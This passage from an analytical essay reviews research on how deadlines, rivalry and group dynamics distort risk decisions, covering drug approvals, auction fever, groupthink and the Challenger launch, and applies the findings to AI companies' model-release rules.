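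However, the researchers didn't have the dates of rejections. If rejections also surge in December, the surge in approvals would show only that regulators decide more cases then. The higher number of adverse effects would still suggest careless approvals, but there might also be careless rejections, which wouldn't appear in the data.

One rough estimate is that hasty December reviews lead to about 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union, or up to 9,000 on less conservative assumptions. The lower figure assumes 77 December approvals a year, each with about 1,200 reports of suspected harm at the normal rate. A 20 percent increase adds roughly 18,500 reports, and 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death. These totals are very uncertain because a report doesn't establish that the drug was to blame. They also leave out the patients who benefited from getting a drug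 sooner. If regulators are too cautious for most of the year, a laxer December might even do some good, though it would be odd to relax the standard only in that month.

The researchers suggest one remedy, which they have not tested: holding back drugs approved just before the end of a year or a long holiday and reviewing them again in January. An AI company could similarly review its launch-week decision after the announced date has passed, but it would have to delay the release until that review.

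### Which effects have a predictable direction

The first premise depends on errors that favour release, and neither a shortage of time nor stress reliably produces them. Such errors are easier to predict when a fixed date is close and one of the two answers brings immediate credit. The drug studies give this idea reasonable though disputed support. An announced launch fits it quite well, because customers and investors notice a delay on the day, while the harm from a dangerous model may come much later, if at all. Managers could make these errors even when calm and rested, so they would still need a rule. That rule would have to stop the evidence required for release from shrinking as the date approaches, for instance by setting a minimum testing time that applies whatever the launch date.

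## How rivalry raises risk-taking

A rival's launch can give even calm managers a good reason to hurry, but it may also excite them so much that they take bigger risks than beating the rival is worth. Psychologists call this excitement "competitive arousal." Much of the evidence for it comes from auctions, where researchers can compare what people bid with what they had planned to bid.

### The competitive arousal model

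In *Towards a Competitive Arousal Model of Decision-Making* (2005), Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan propose that four things raise arousal: a rival, time pressure, an audience and the prospect of being first. They argue that arousal strengthens the wish to win and makes it harder to think carefully, so people pay or risk more than they had planned. In auctions, this leads to "auction fever", in which people bid past their own limits.

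*Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) gives an earlier version that explains the steps in more detail but leaves out being first. In this version, a rival provokes something like mild anger and a desire to win. Being watched is also arousing, and aroused people fall back on habit, so practised bidders keep bidding. Novices keep bidding because they are too flustered to think. Time pressure adds to the arousal and leaves less time for second thoughts. The step about habit is weak, since a bidder who habitually stops at her limit should do so more reliably when aroused.

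CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything*, a summary of an article that Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan wrote for managers, counts media attention and scrutiny by colleagues as forms of audience, like the crowd in an auction room. It also says that rivalry is especially intense when there are few competitors.

### Evidence from auctions

In 1999 Chicago displayed fibreglass cows on its streets and then auctioned them for charity. The auctioneers expected an average of $3,217 for the cows sold online and $4,081 for those sold live. The actual averages were $18,051 online and $32,300 live. These prices alone don't show auction fever, because the auctioneers may have guessed too low and the bidders were also giving to charity.

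Malhotra and Murnighan looked instead at when bidders exceeded limits they had stated. A calm bidder would do this only for a strategic reason, for instance if other bids suggested that a cow was worth more than she had thought. If bidders were trying to justify the time they had spent, those who had spent longest would be the most likely to exceed their limits. If they were aroused, they would exceed their limits near the end, with only a few rivals left. According to Ku, the data supported arousal best, time spent somewhat, and calm calculation little. But people still bidding near the end of an auction are usually the ones who want the item most, so they might exceed their limits more often even if they were calm.

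In *The desire to win* (2010), Malhotra measured the motives of online bidders during their auctions. Bidders had a stronger desire to win when they faced both rivalry and time pressure, even though winning was costly and would bring no strategic advantage. Strategy is therefore a less likely explanation, but again, the bidders who faced a rival in the last minutes may have been more eager to win from the start.

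People can also overpay without any excitement. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $10 million, and their estimates range from $7 million to $13 million. The company with the highest estimate will probably win and pay too much, even if all five are calm. Economists call this the winner's curse. The medical-device maker Boston Scientific may have suffered from it in 2006, when it outbid Johnson & Johnson for Guidant and paid so much that its shares lost almost a third of their value. Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, mention the deal as an example of bidders getting carried away, but acknowledge that companies may also have strategic reasons to keep bidding, such as defending their market position.

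The winner's curse explains why people pay too much, but not why they exceed their own limits. They may exceed them because they learn from other people's bids. If an oil field would be worth the same to every company, each rival's bid is evidence of its value, so a sensible bidder may raise her limit when others bid high.

The 2005 paper includes an experiment in which learning and rivalry should have opposite effects. According to Scientific American's *Meeting Your Match*, participants imagined bidding for a one-of-a-kind item for which they had agreed to pay no more than $150. In the final round, the researchers told some of them that eight other bidders remained and others that only one did. Everyone then heard that a competitor had bid $150. Eight remaining bidders are better evidence that the item is valuable, so people who were learning should have exceeded the limit more often when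 they faced eight. Instead, those facing a single rival were far more likely to exceed it, and they reported much more excitement and anxiety. However, the participants weren't spending real money. One more bid is also more likely to win against one opponent than against eight, so a calm person might think it more worthwhile to try.

In two experiments with real money at stake, Adam, Ku and Lux (2019, *Auction fever*) aroused people in ways unrelated to the auction, and those people bid more. Because this arousal gave bidders no information about the item's value or their chances of winning it, the experiments are the best evidence that arousal itself raises bids. They do not show how much arousal a business rival causes.

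Lee and Malmendier used a different check on value in *The Bidder's Curse* (2007). They studied eBay auctions of goods also sold at a fixed price on the same web page. Nobody should bid more than that price, however much they want the item. Some people did, but they may have forgotten to check the fixed price again. Lee and Malmendier also point out that a few such people are enough to affect prices, because the highest bidder wins. Similarly, the first AI company to release a dangerous model might be the one whose judgment had suffered most.

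### Rivals in football and in the laboratory

Psychologists distinguish rivals from other competitors. Rivalries tend to develop between competitors who are similar, evenly matched and meet repeatedly. The psychologist Gavin Kilduff analysed six years of results from a running club and found that runners ran five kilometres 20 to 30 seconds faster when a rival was in the race. He and his colleagues also found that students who had just recalled a rival were more likely to exaggerate their scores on a puzzle. If rivalry has a similar effect at work, it could distort how people report test results as well as how much risk they accept.

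*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied risk-taking in 2,048 professional American football games played between 2002 and 2010. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which worked 98.6 percent of the time, or try a riskier play for two points, which worked 45.7 percent of the time. The kick therefore yields more on average, 0.99 points compared with 0.91. The study also covered fourth downs, when a team has one attempt left to advance the ball far enough to keep it. The team can kick, the cautious choice, or "go for it" and risk giving the other side the ball in a good position to score.

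To identify rivals, the researchers combined a list of famous rivalries, counts of web pages and the opinions of knowledgeable fans. They then adjusted for the score, the time left, the position of the ball, the strength of the teams and other differences between games. Using the list of famous rivalries, they estimated these rates:

| Risky choice | Against other teams | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|
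| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% |
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% |

The first difference amounts to about one extra attempt for every 55 touchdowns. Neither difference is statistically significant without an adjustment for each team's and each season's usual level of risk. The adjustment is reasonable, because some coaches gamble more than others whoever they are playing, but the results are less convincing because they depend on it.

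To and colleagues didn't measure the coaches' arousal, and a coach may have sound reasons to play differently against a rival. They found that risky plays were no more likely to succeed against rivals, so better odds don't explain the difference. But owners and fans may forgive a failed gamble more readily in a game they badly want to win. If coaches are normally too cautious because they fear criticism, rivalry might even improve their decisions.

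They also took into account how many other teams could overtake a team in the standings. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (2007), a study of NASCAR racing, Bothner, Kang and Stuart had found that competitors take more risk when more of the others could overtake them in the rankings. A driver about to lose several places may gamble because he is agitated, but he may also have good reason to, because he could lose those places by driving cautiously.

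The size of the prizes also affects risk-taking. Suppose a driver in second place can try to overtake the leader, with a 40 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of crashing and earning nothing. If second place pays $50,000 and first pays $60,000, the attempt is worth $24,000 on average, so he should stay in second. If first place pays $200,000, the attempt is worth $80,000 on average, and a calm driver who cares about his average winnings will try it. Becker and Huselid found in 1992 that larger gaps between prizes led to more risk-taking in stock-car races. Formal models of AI races rely on incentives of this kind, which exist even when everyone is calm.

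In an experiment at the University of Arizona, To and colleagues held the prize constant. They recruited students who felt strong loyalty to the university and strong rivalry towards Arizona State, as did most of the students they screened. Each student played against an assistant who wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, which Arizona fans don't regard as much of a rival. Before the game, the students spent five minutes writing about the relationship between their own university and their opponent's.

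In each round, a student turned over cards from a set of 32 and could stop at any time. Thirty of the cards earned ten points each, and the other two wiped out the round's score. The player with more points at the end would win a dollar. Over the four rounds that counted, the 137 students in the analysis turned over an average of 81 cards against a rival and 69 against a non-rival, or about 20 and 17 a round. Their heart rates rose by about 8 beats a minute against a rival and 3 against a non-rival. Students whose heart rates rose more also turned over more cards, as did those who reported thinking more about success and gains.

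The extra cards were a bad bet at the stated odds. A player who plans to turn over ten cards has a 47 percent chance of avoiding both bad ones, so she can expect about 47 points a round. If she plans to turn over 17, she can expect about 36 points, and with 20 only about 27. Students in both groups therefore took too much risk if they wanted the highest average score, and those facing a rival took even more. But the researchers had arranged for the bad cards to turn up late in most rounds, so some students may have decided that the odds were better than the stated ones.

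The hats didn't change the prize or the rules, so the money at stake can't explain the difference. But these students may have valued beating Arizona State more than beating Colorado, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that preference from the effect of arousal. The researchers also didn't change heart rates directly, so a faster pulse may have accompanied the risk-taking without causing it.

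Competition may also raise arousal without making people take more risk. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson assigned 115 people to play a version of the same card game with or without competition. Those who competed were more aroused but took no more risk overall. This is compatible with To and colleagues' result, because they compared a rival with another opponent, not competition with no competition. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, competition and the arousal it causes don't necessarily make managers reckless.

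### Limits set beforehand

If arousal makes people overbid, an unenforced bidding limit should fail just when they need it, in the last minutes against a determined opponent. A calm bidder should keep to her limit unless she learns something new about the item.

Hafenbrädl and Woike tested limits in a "dollar auction". The highest bidder wins a sum of money, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Suppose someone has bid 48 cents for a prize of 50 cents and an opponent bids 50. The first bidder loses 48 cents if she stops, but only 2 if she bids 52 and wins. The opponent then faces the same choice, and both can end up paying far more than the prize is worth. In Murnighan's class for executives, the bidding for a $20 bill reached $2,000.

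In the first experiment, groups of four Swiss students bid for 10 francs. Without limits, the highest bid passed 10 francs in six of seven groups. The researchers then asked 28 other students to imagine how the auction would go and set a maximum bid, and 24 chose 10 francs or less. The screen displayed each student's limit and showed a warning when they passed it, but 11 of them still went over, and bidding exceeded 10 francs in five of the seven groups.

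A later experiment with 1,001 people, only some of whom set limits, tested more precisely whether setting a limit lowers bids. Participants bid for 50 cents against a computer programmed to bid much as earlier participants had. The average highest bid was 43 cents among people who had set a limit and 42 among those who hadn't, and 61 percent of those with a limit exceeded it. With a sample this large, the result makes it unlikely that setting a limit lowers bids by five cents or more. In another experiment, asking people to imagine the moment when an opponent bids 50 cents against their 48 didn't help either.

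Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute these failures to an empathy gap, in which calm people don't foresee how much they will want to win. This is plausible, and people who reported stronger positive feelings, such as excitement, bid more. But participants in the online experiments knew they were playing against a computer rather than a human rival, and the auction's rules give even a calm person a reason to make one more bid. The experiments are therefore better evidence that unenforced limits fail than that arousal causes the failure.

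Learning about other people's losses worked better. When participants in the large experiment first saw how earlier bidders had fared, their average highest bid fell to 34 cents. People who had already played a dollar auction also bid less in a second game. Showing managers what happened after other rushed launches might therefore restrain them more than asking them to name a limit.

Hafenbrädl and Woike didn't test a limit that bidders couldn't exceed. To and colleagues suggest that rival traders could fix their maximum investments before the trading day begins, but they didn't test this either. Such a limit would stop people from bidding more, but it would also stop a bidder who had learned that the item was worth more than she thought. A release rule could reduce this problem by letting managers change their plans after a new test result but not after a rival's announcement. But managers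 couldn't respond to the announcement even if it gave them a stronger reason not to wait.

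## Groupthink and the effect of outside threat on groups

A company usually decides on a release in a meeting, where managers respond to one another as well as to a deadline or a rival. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Groupthink* that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. He thought the danger was greatest in a crisis that puts everyone under intense stress. If he was right, a rival's launch could make a release decision worse even if no single manager became reckless.

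### Janis's causal chain

Janis built the theory on decisions by American leaders. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists the four failures Janis began with: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan of aid to post-war Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added another failure, the Nixon White House's cover-up of the Watergate burglary.

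*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full version of the theory, in which groupthink starts with a cohesive group, whose members like one another or value belonging to it. Cohesion is necessary but not enough. The organization may add to the risk if it insulates the group from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks a methodical procedure, or picks members with similar backgrounds. The situation may also add to it if the group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or if a recent failure has shaken its confidence.

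Under these conditions, members strive for agreement, and eight symptoms follow. They feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and underrate their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, keep quiet about their own doubts and take others' silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome information. The group then considers few options, consults few experts and makes no plans for failure, so it is likely to decide badly.

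Janis illustrates several symptoms with the Bay of Pigs invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings. At a birthday party, the president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside, told him that "the President has made up his mind" and said not to push it further. At the most crucial meeting, the president went round the table for a vote but didn't call on Schlesinger.

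Janis thought that members of such groups mostly suppress their doubts without meaning to. Schlesinger, however, knew that he disagreed. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a company can use an anonymous questionnaire to find doubts that a manager is keeping to herself, but not doubts she has talked herself out of. Esser reports that Clark McCauley reexamined six groupthink decisions and found that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, people agreed in public but not in private.

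### Checking the historical cases

In 1992 Philip Tetlock and his colleagues made what Esser considers the most rigorous study of the cases. For each of ten decisions, they used a standard set of descriptions to record how the group had behaved, according to books and articles about it. They then compared each group with an ideal example of groupthink and an ideal example of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Of three further decisions in which he had suspected groupthink, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted the pattern, but the American attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran did not.

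Tetlock and his colleagues also tested the causal chain. They found strong links between the organization's faults and striving for agreement, between that striving and the symptoms of groupthink, and between the symptoms and poor decision-making. Cohesion and a threatening situation had little or no effect. Ten cases are very few for testing a chain with this many links, so even the strong links are uncertain.

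The weak result for threat may be due to the choice of cases. Aldag and Fuller point out that all eight decisions McCauley studied, including the two good ones, involved high cohesion and high outside threat. Cases chosen from international crises can't show whether threat harms decisions, because they include no low-threat decisions for comparison. The two good decisions do show that a group can decide well under severe threat.

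A 1987 study by Herek, Janis and Huth supports the last link, from poor decision-making to poor outcomes. They scored decision-making in 19 international crises for seven defects, such as considering too few options. The more defects a decision had, the worse the outcome was for American interests and the more international conflict followed. But Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision ended badly infer that the group worked badly. Herek and his colleagues scored the outcomes separately from the defects, which reduces this bias, but the historians they relied on would have known how each crisis ended.

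Newer evidence has also weakened Janis's account of two of his main cases. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs suggest that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by how much each might hurt them politically and damage their reputations. The wish to keep the group together seems to have mattered less than Janis believed. A president who protects his reputation may be reasoning clearly about his own interests. Likewise, a chief executive might release a model early because she would lose the board's confidence if she delayed, and a franker discussion with her colleagues would not remove that motive.

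### Groupthink readings of the Challenger launch

Several researchers have applied the theory to NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing its crew. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) found 88 statements relevant to groupthink in the presidential commission's report on the accident. Twice as many statements indicated groupthink as indicated its absence, and the ratio rose during the 24 hours before the launch.

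Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) concluded from the same report that the group was cohesive and insulated, that its leader had pushed a preferred answer, and that it showed all eight symptoms of groupthink. However, according to Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Esser and Lindoerfer had found little evidence of mutual liking or a biased leader. They had found an illusion of invulnerability, but Esser did not count it among the symptoms when he reread the report in 1995. These differences suggest that the coding depends heavily on who reads the report.

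The two-to-one ratio would mean more if someone had applied the same coding to a successful launch. Esser and Lindoerfer admit that they had no comparison group and that their results might fit any theory of poor decision-making. The commission was looking for what had gone wrong, so its report would naturally contain more about silenced doubts than about useful arguments. Aldag and Fuller also object that groups tend to converge as they approach a decision. Signs of agreement would probably have increased in the final day even if the engineers had persuaded NASA to postpone the launch.

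In a fairer test, coders would read the records of several launch decisions, with the outcomes removed, and try to identify those that ended in disaster. This is hard to arrange for *Challenger*, but an AI company could do it with its own release meetings if it kept good minutes and waited to see which models caused problems.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers create the conditions. Of Janis's conditions, a biased leader has the most consistent support. In one experiment that Esser reviews, Carrie Leana asked groups of students to decide which employees a business should lay off. Groups whose leaders pressed their own views proposed and discussed fewer solutions. They also tended to accept the leader's solution, although members agreed with it less in private. Aldag and Fuller find such results unsurprising, since a leader who discourages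 discussion of other options will almost by definition hear fewer of them. The results are still useful to a company choosing how to run a meeting, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the theory.

Three of the four experiments on decision procedures gave some support to the idea that groups do worse without a good procedure. Janis thought cohesion was essential to groupthink, but a pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. In Leana's experiment, strangers withheld more information than students who had worked together for 15 weeks, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with those they know.

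Turner and colleagues tested threat and cohesion together. In their first experiment, 60 groups of three students had to advise a factory where work kept piling up in front of an ageing worker called Joe. Solutions earned from 1 to 7 points. Hiring extra workers, which the case ruled out, earned 1, removing Joe from his post 3, promoting him 4, and rotating the workers every hour 7.

To make some groups cohesive, the researchers gave them name tags with a group name and had them list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. The researchers also threatened the image of half the groups by filming them and telling them that recordings of groups that worked badly would be shown in training classes. The table gives the average scores.

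| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Loosely connected groups performed better under threat and cohesive groups performed worse, although the decline among cohesive groups was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with 41 cohesive groups, solution quality averaged 3.66 under low threat and 2.17 under high threat. Haste doesn't explain the poorer solutions, because the high-threat groups took about 26 minutes and the low-threat groups about 20.

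Some threatened groups in that later experiment also had background music and were told it would probably distract them and harm their work. They did as well as the groups under low threat, scoring 3.68, though they reported feeling just as threatened as the threatened groups without music. The music itself had made no difference in a separate test. Turner and colleagues think that people who fear failure protect their group's image, even in ways that harm its work, and that having an excuse for failure makes this unnecessary.

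A release rule might work as an excuse of this kind. If a company's policy requires another ten days of testing, its managers can tell investors that they are following the policy, so the delay reflects less on the team. This is speculation, because the students had an excuse for failing, not for waiting. Turner and colleagues also suspect that some of Janis's own remedies, such as calling in outside experts or holding a second meeting, could backfire if they made the group feel more threatened. If so, these ordinary remedies may be a less reliable alternative to a binding rule than they appear.

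Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions but, contrary to the theory, did not report more symptoms of groupthink than other groups. In the first experiment, cohesive groups reported less self-censorship. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice or admit such symptoms, but the theory is hard to test if its intermediate steps can't be observed.

*A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (Park, 2000) measured all 24 variables in Janis's model by filming and analysing the discussions of 64 four-person groups. Only two of 23 predictions about the effects of individual variables held up. At the conventional 5 percent threshold, about one of 23 tests would succeed by chance. But 64 groups could easily be too few to detect modest effects, and Park assembled the groups for the study. Students and temporary groups have no careers at stake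 and no history with their leader, so poor laboratory results are weaker evidence against a theory about presidents and their advisers.

### Threat-rigidity

In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed a different account of groups under threat. According to their threat-rigidity theory, a threatened group takes in less information and leaves control to fewer people, and so falls back on familiar responses. This can happen even if the group is not cohesive or anxious to agree. After a rival's launch, for example, a chief executive might stop consulting the safety team and decide on a response with two deputies.

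Gladstein and Reilly tested both predictions in 1985 with a management game called Tycoon. Aldag and Fuller report that greater threat raised stress and narrowed the information that groups used, but did not significantly change how widely members shared control. Gladstein and Reilly suggested that the groups' habits and the demands of the task might have kept control from becoming more concentrated. The result could be different in a company with a strong hierarchy.

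Threat may not even narrow the information a group considers. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, threatened groups listed about as many options and recalled about as many facts as unthreatened groups, and they said they were less inclined to stop looking once they had an acceptable answer. But the threats differed, and the experiments relied on members' reports after the discussion.

If threat does make groups fall back on habit, the kind of mistake they make depends on the habit. A company that has released every model on schedule would probably release the next one, while a company used to long reviews might delay even a safe model.

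### What carries over to release decisions

The finding most relevant to the premise that judgment predictably worsens under pressure is that a threat to a cohesive group's image can lower the quality of its decisions. However, this finding comes from students solving a single factory problem, and the same threat improved decisions in other groups. It also concerns the quality of decisions rather than their riskiness, since a group could choose a mediocre solution, such as removing a worker from his post, without taking a gamble.

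The findings on leaders have better support, although a domineering chief executive is domineering even when no launch is near. A launch could still make the problem worse. Once a company has announced a date, everyone in the meeting knows which answer its leader has committed to, even if she normally keeps her views to herself. That would push the group's errors towards release. Nobody has tested this directly, but the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about cohesion or stress.

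Rules about how to run the meeting could help. Neck and Moorhead (1992) studied the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean. The jury met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of his symptoms, which they credited to its methodical procedure. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one jury and they also knew how the trial ended, but together with the experiments it gives a company some reason to set its meeting procedure in advance. For instance, the company could require each member to write down a judgment before the leader speaks.

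Another remedy is to tell members that they will have to answer for the decision. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991) found that this made groups less willing to take risks. But they expected it to help only when a group fears failure, not when it sees a chance of great success, and many teams are likely to see a launch as such a chance.

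## The Challenger launch decision

Engineers warned against launching *Challenger* because of the cold, and their own managers overruled them on the night of January 27, 1986. The shuttle broke apart the next day, 73 seconds into its flight. The decision is probably the best-known case of people under launch pressure setting aside a warning. It is also unusually well documented, because a presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers questioned most of those involved.

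### Damaged seals and waived limits

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint had to keep burning gas from escaping. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

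A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly when they should have closed, which could leave the second ring useless as a backup. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol disagreed and the basic design stayed the same. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint, the kind of joint that later failed on *Challenger*. NASA never found deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody mentioned the damage from the second flight at the top-level review before the third.

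By the end of 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. The joint therefore didn't meet a 1977 requirement that shuttle systems be able to survive a failure. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, NASA formally waived the requirement for the joint. Two shuttle managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

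Damage became common in 1984, partly because NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the seals for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas came through them. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA relied on that margin of about 5 percent and continued to fly.

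Two flights in 1985 cast doubt on this reasoning. In January a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and engineers later found jet-black soot beyond a primary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it could happen again, but judged the risk acceptable. In April a primary ring in a nozzle joint, at the lower end of a booster, never sealed. Gas eroded 0.171 inches of the ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and also damaged the second ring.

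Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint. Marshall's written definition kept a constraint in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude it wouldn't occur on the coming flight. Mulloy took it to mean that he had to review the latest damage and confirm it was within past experience. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and gas eroded nozzle rings on four of them.

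The constraint didn't cover the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close old entries in the problem-tracking system. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memorandum with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked him why, he said he had been asked to. Staff marked the problem closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake and that he had rejected the request, but because the problem was marked closed, the constraint didn't come up as an open item in the reviews for *Challenger*.

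### The night of January 27

High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27. Forecasters then predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C, and NASA asked each team to consider what the cold might do to its equipment. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and at 8:45 that evening they explained why in a teleconference with Marshall's managers, some of whom were at the launch site in Florida.

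Cold rubber is stiffer, so a cold ring takes longer to move into the gap it has to seal. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later compared this to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch until the rings reached 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier shuttle flight.

Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said NASA might not be able to launch until April with such a limit.

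Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, at first said he couldn't recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over their photographs and sketches again until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken in favour.

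The launch director and the two most senior officials in the launch chain told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. *Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C).

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. That night, people compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread across temperatures from 53 to 75°F. Counting the undamaged flights as well, the Rogers Commission found that all four flights at 63°F or below had shown damage or overheating, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Those counts match the field joints alone. Including the nozzle joints from the Commission's table raises the count for the warmer flights to ten of 20. The colder flights still look worse, but the pattern was less obvious than it seems in hindsight.

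### The reversed burden of proof

Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. He didn't notice the change until days later, though Boisjoly had felt it during the meeting.

When evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Nobody could show whether the joints would seal at 31°F. Under the usual standard, which required proof that a launch was safe, NASA would have waited, but it launched because the standard had been reversed to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

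The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met the reversed standard. Five of the six field joints held, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. If each joint had, say, a 5 percent chance of failing in the cold, an engineer who examined any one joint would expect it to hold, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

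No one seems to have decided to reverse the burden of proof, but Mulloy's objection suggests how it could have happened. NASA had no written limit for joint temperature, so he treated the launch as the settled plan and the 53°F limit as a proposal that needed evidence. If the limit had already been in the launch criteria, he would have had to argue for an exception. An early rule can therefore be useful even if its writers can't foresee the dispute, because it determines which side has to provide evidence.

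### Schedule pressure and go fever

One explanation of the decision is "go fever", a team's growing urge to launch despite warnings. NASA was in a hurry. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, though the Rogers Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72-hour weeks, according to AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018). *Shuttle panel cites time, equipment pressures on NASA* (Roland, 1986) reported that crews had too little time to train and that spare parts were running critically short.

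The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure throughout NASA that "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee accepted that Congress, including the committee, had helped create that pressure. It also found that engineers had recognized the problem early enough to redesign the joint, but schedules and costs had come before safety.

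This is good evidence of pressure over several years, but it doesn't show that on January 27 the managers felt an overpowering urge to launch. The shuttle flight before *Challenger* had taken off only on its seventh scheduled attempt, and the press had ridiculed NASA for the delays. In his memoir *Challenger*, Arnold Aldrich (2008), who managed the shuttle program at the time, insists that the media could never goad NASA into a launch decision, though he admits that constant ridicule affected the mood of the team's meetings. He also says that nobody in Washington pressed him to launch.

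Aldrich was defending a decision he had taken part in, and people are poor judges of what influences them. But he also describes an event that simple go fever doesn't easily explain. On January 25 the same team postponed *Challenger*'s launch because forecasters expected rain, and the weather turned out to be good. Aldrich thinks the team was more cautious because its members remembered how foolish they had felt two weeks earlier, when they continued a countdown despite a poor forecast and had to stop in a downpour. Missing the good weather, and then losing a day to a stuck hatch bolt and rising winds, may have made them more eager to launch on the 28th, though this is a guess.

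It is also unclear whether excitement changed minds at Thiokol. Lund and Mason remembered their private discussion as unemotional and rational, and Mason said that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him, though both men had an obvious interest in saying so. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. If so, they may have been calm, and a cooling-off period would not have removed their reason to please NASA.

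### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the records of the launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that she had planned to look for broken rules to test whether the launch was a case of misconduct. The evidence challenged her initial view, and she eventually argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures and had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal because earlier damage had done no harm. She called this the normalization of deviance.

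The O-ring history fits her account well. NASA at first expected no erosion, then accepted some, and then kept flying after erosion exceeded the calculated maximum. It took each damaged ring that held as evidence that others would hold too. Aldrich recalls that Mulloy regularly waived the requirement to report such damage as an anomaly because NASA had already accepted the same conditions.

Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Twenty-four successful flights are only weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights about 8 percent of the time. None of the 24 flights had flown with joints at 31°F.

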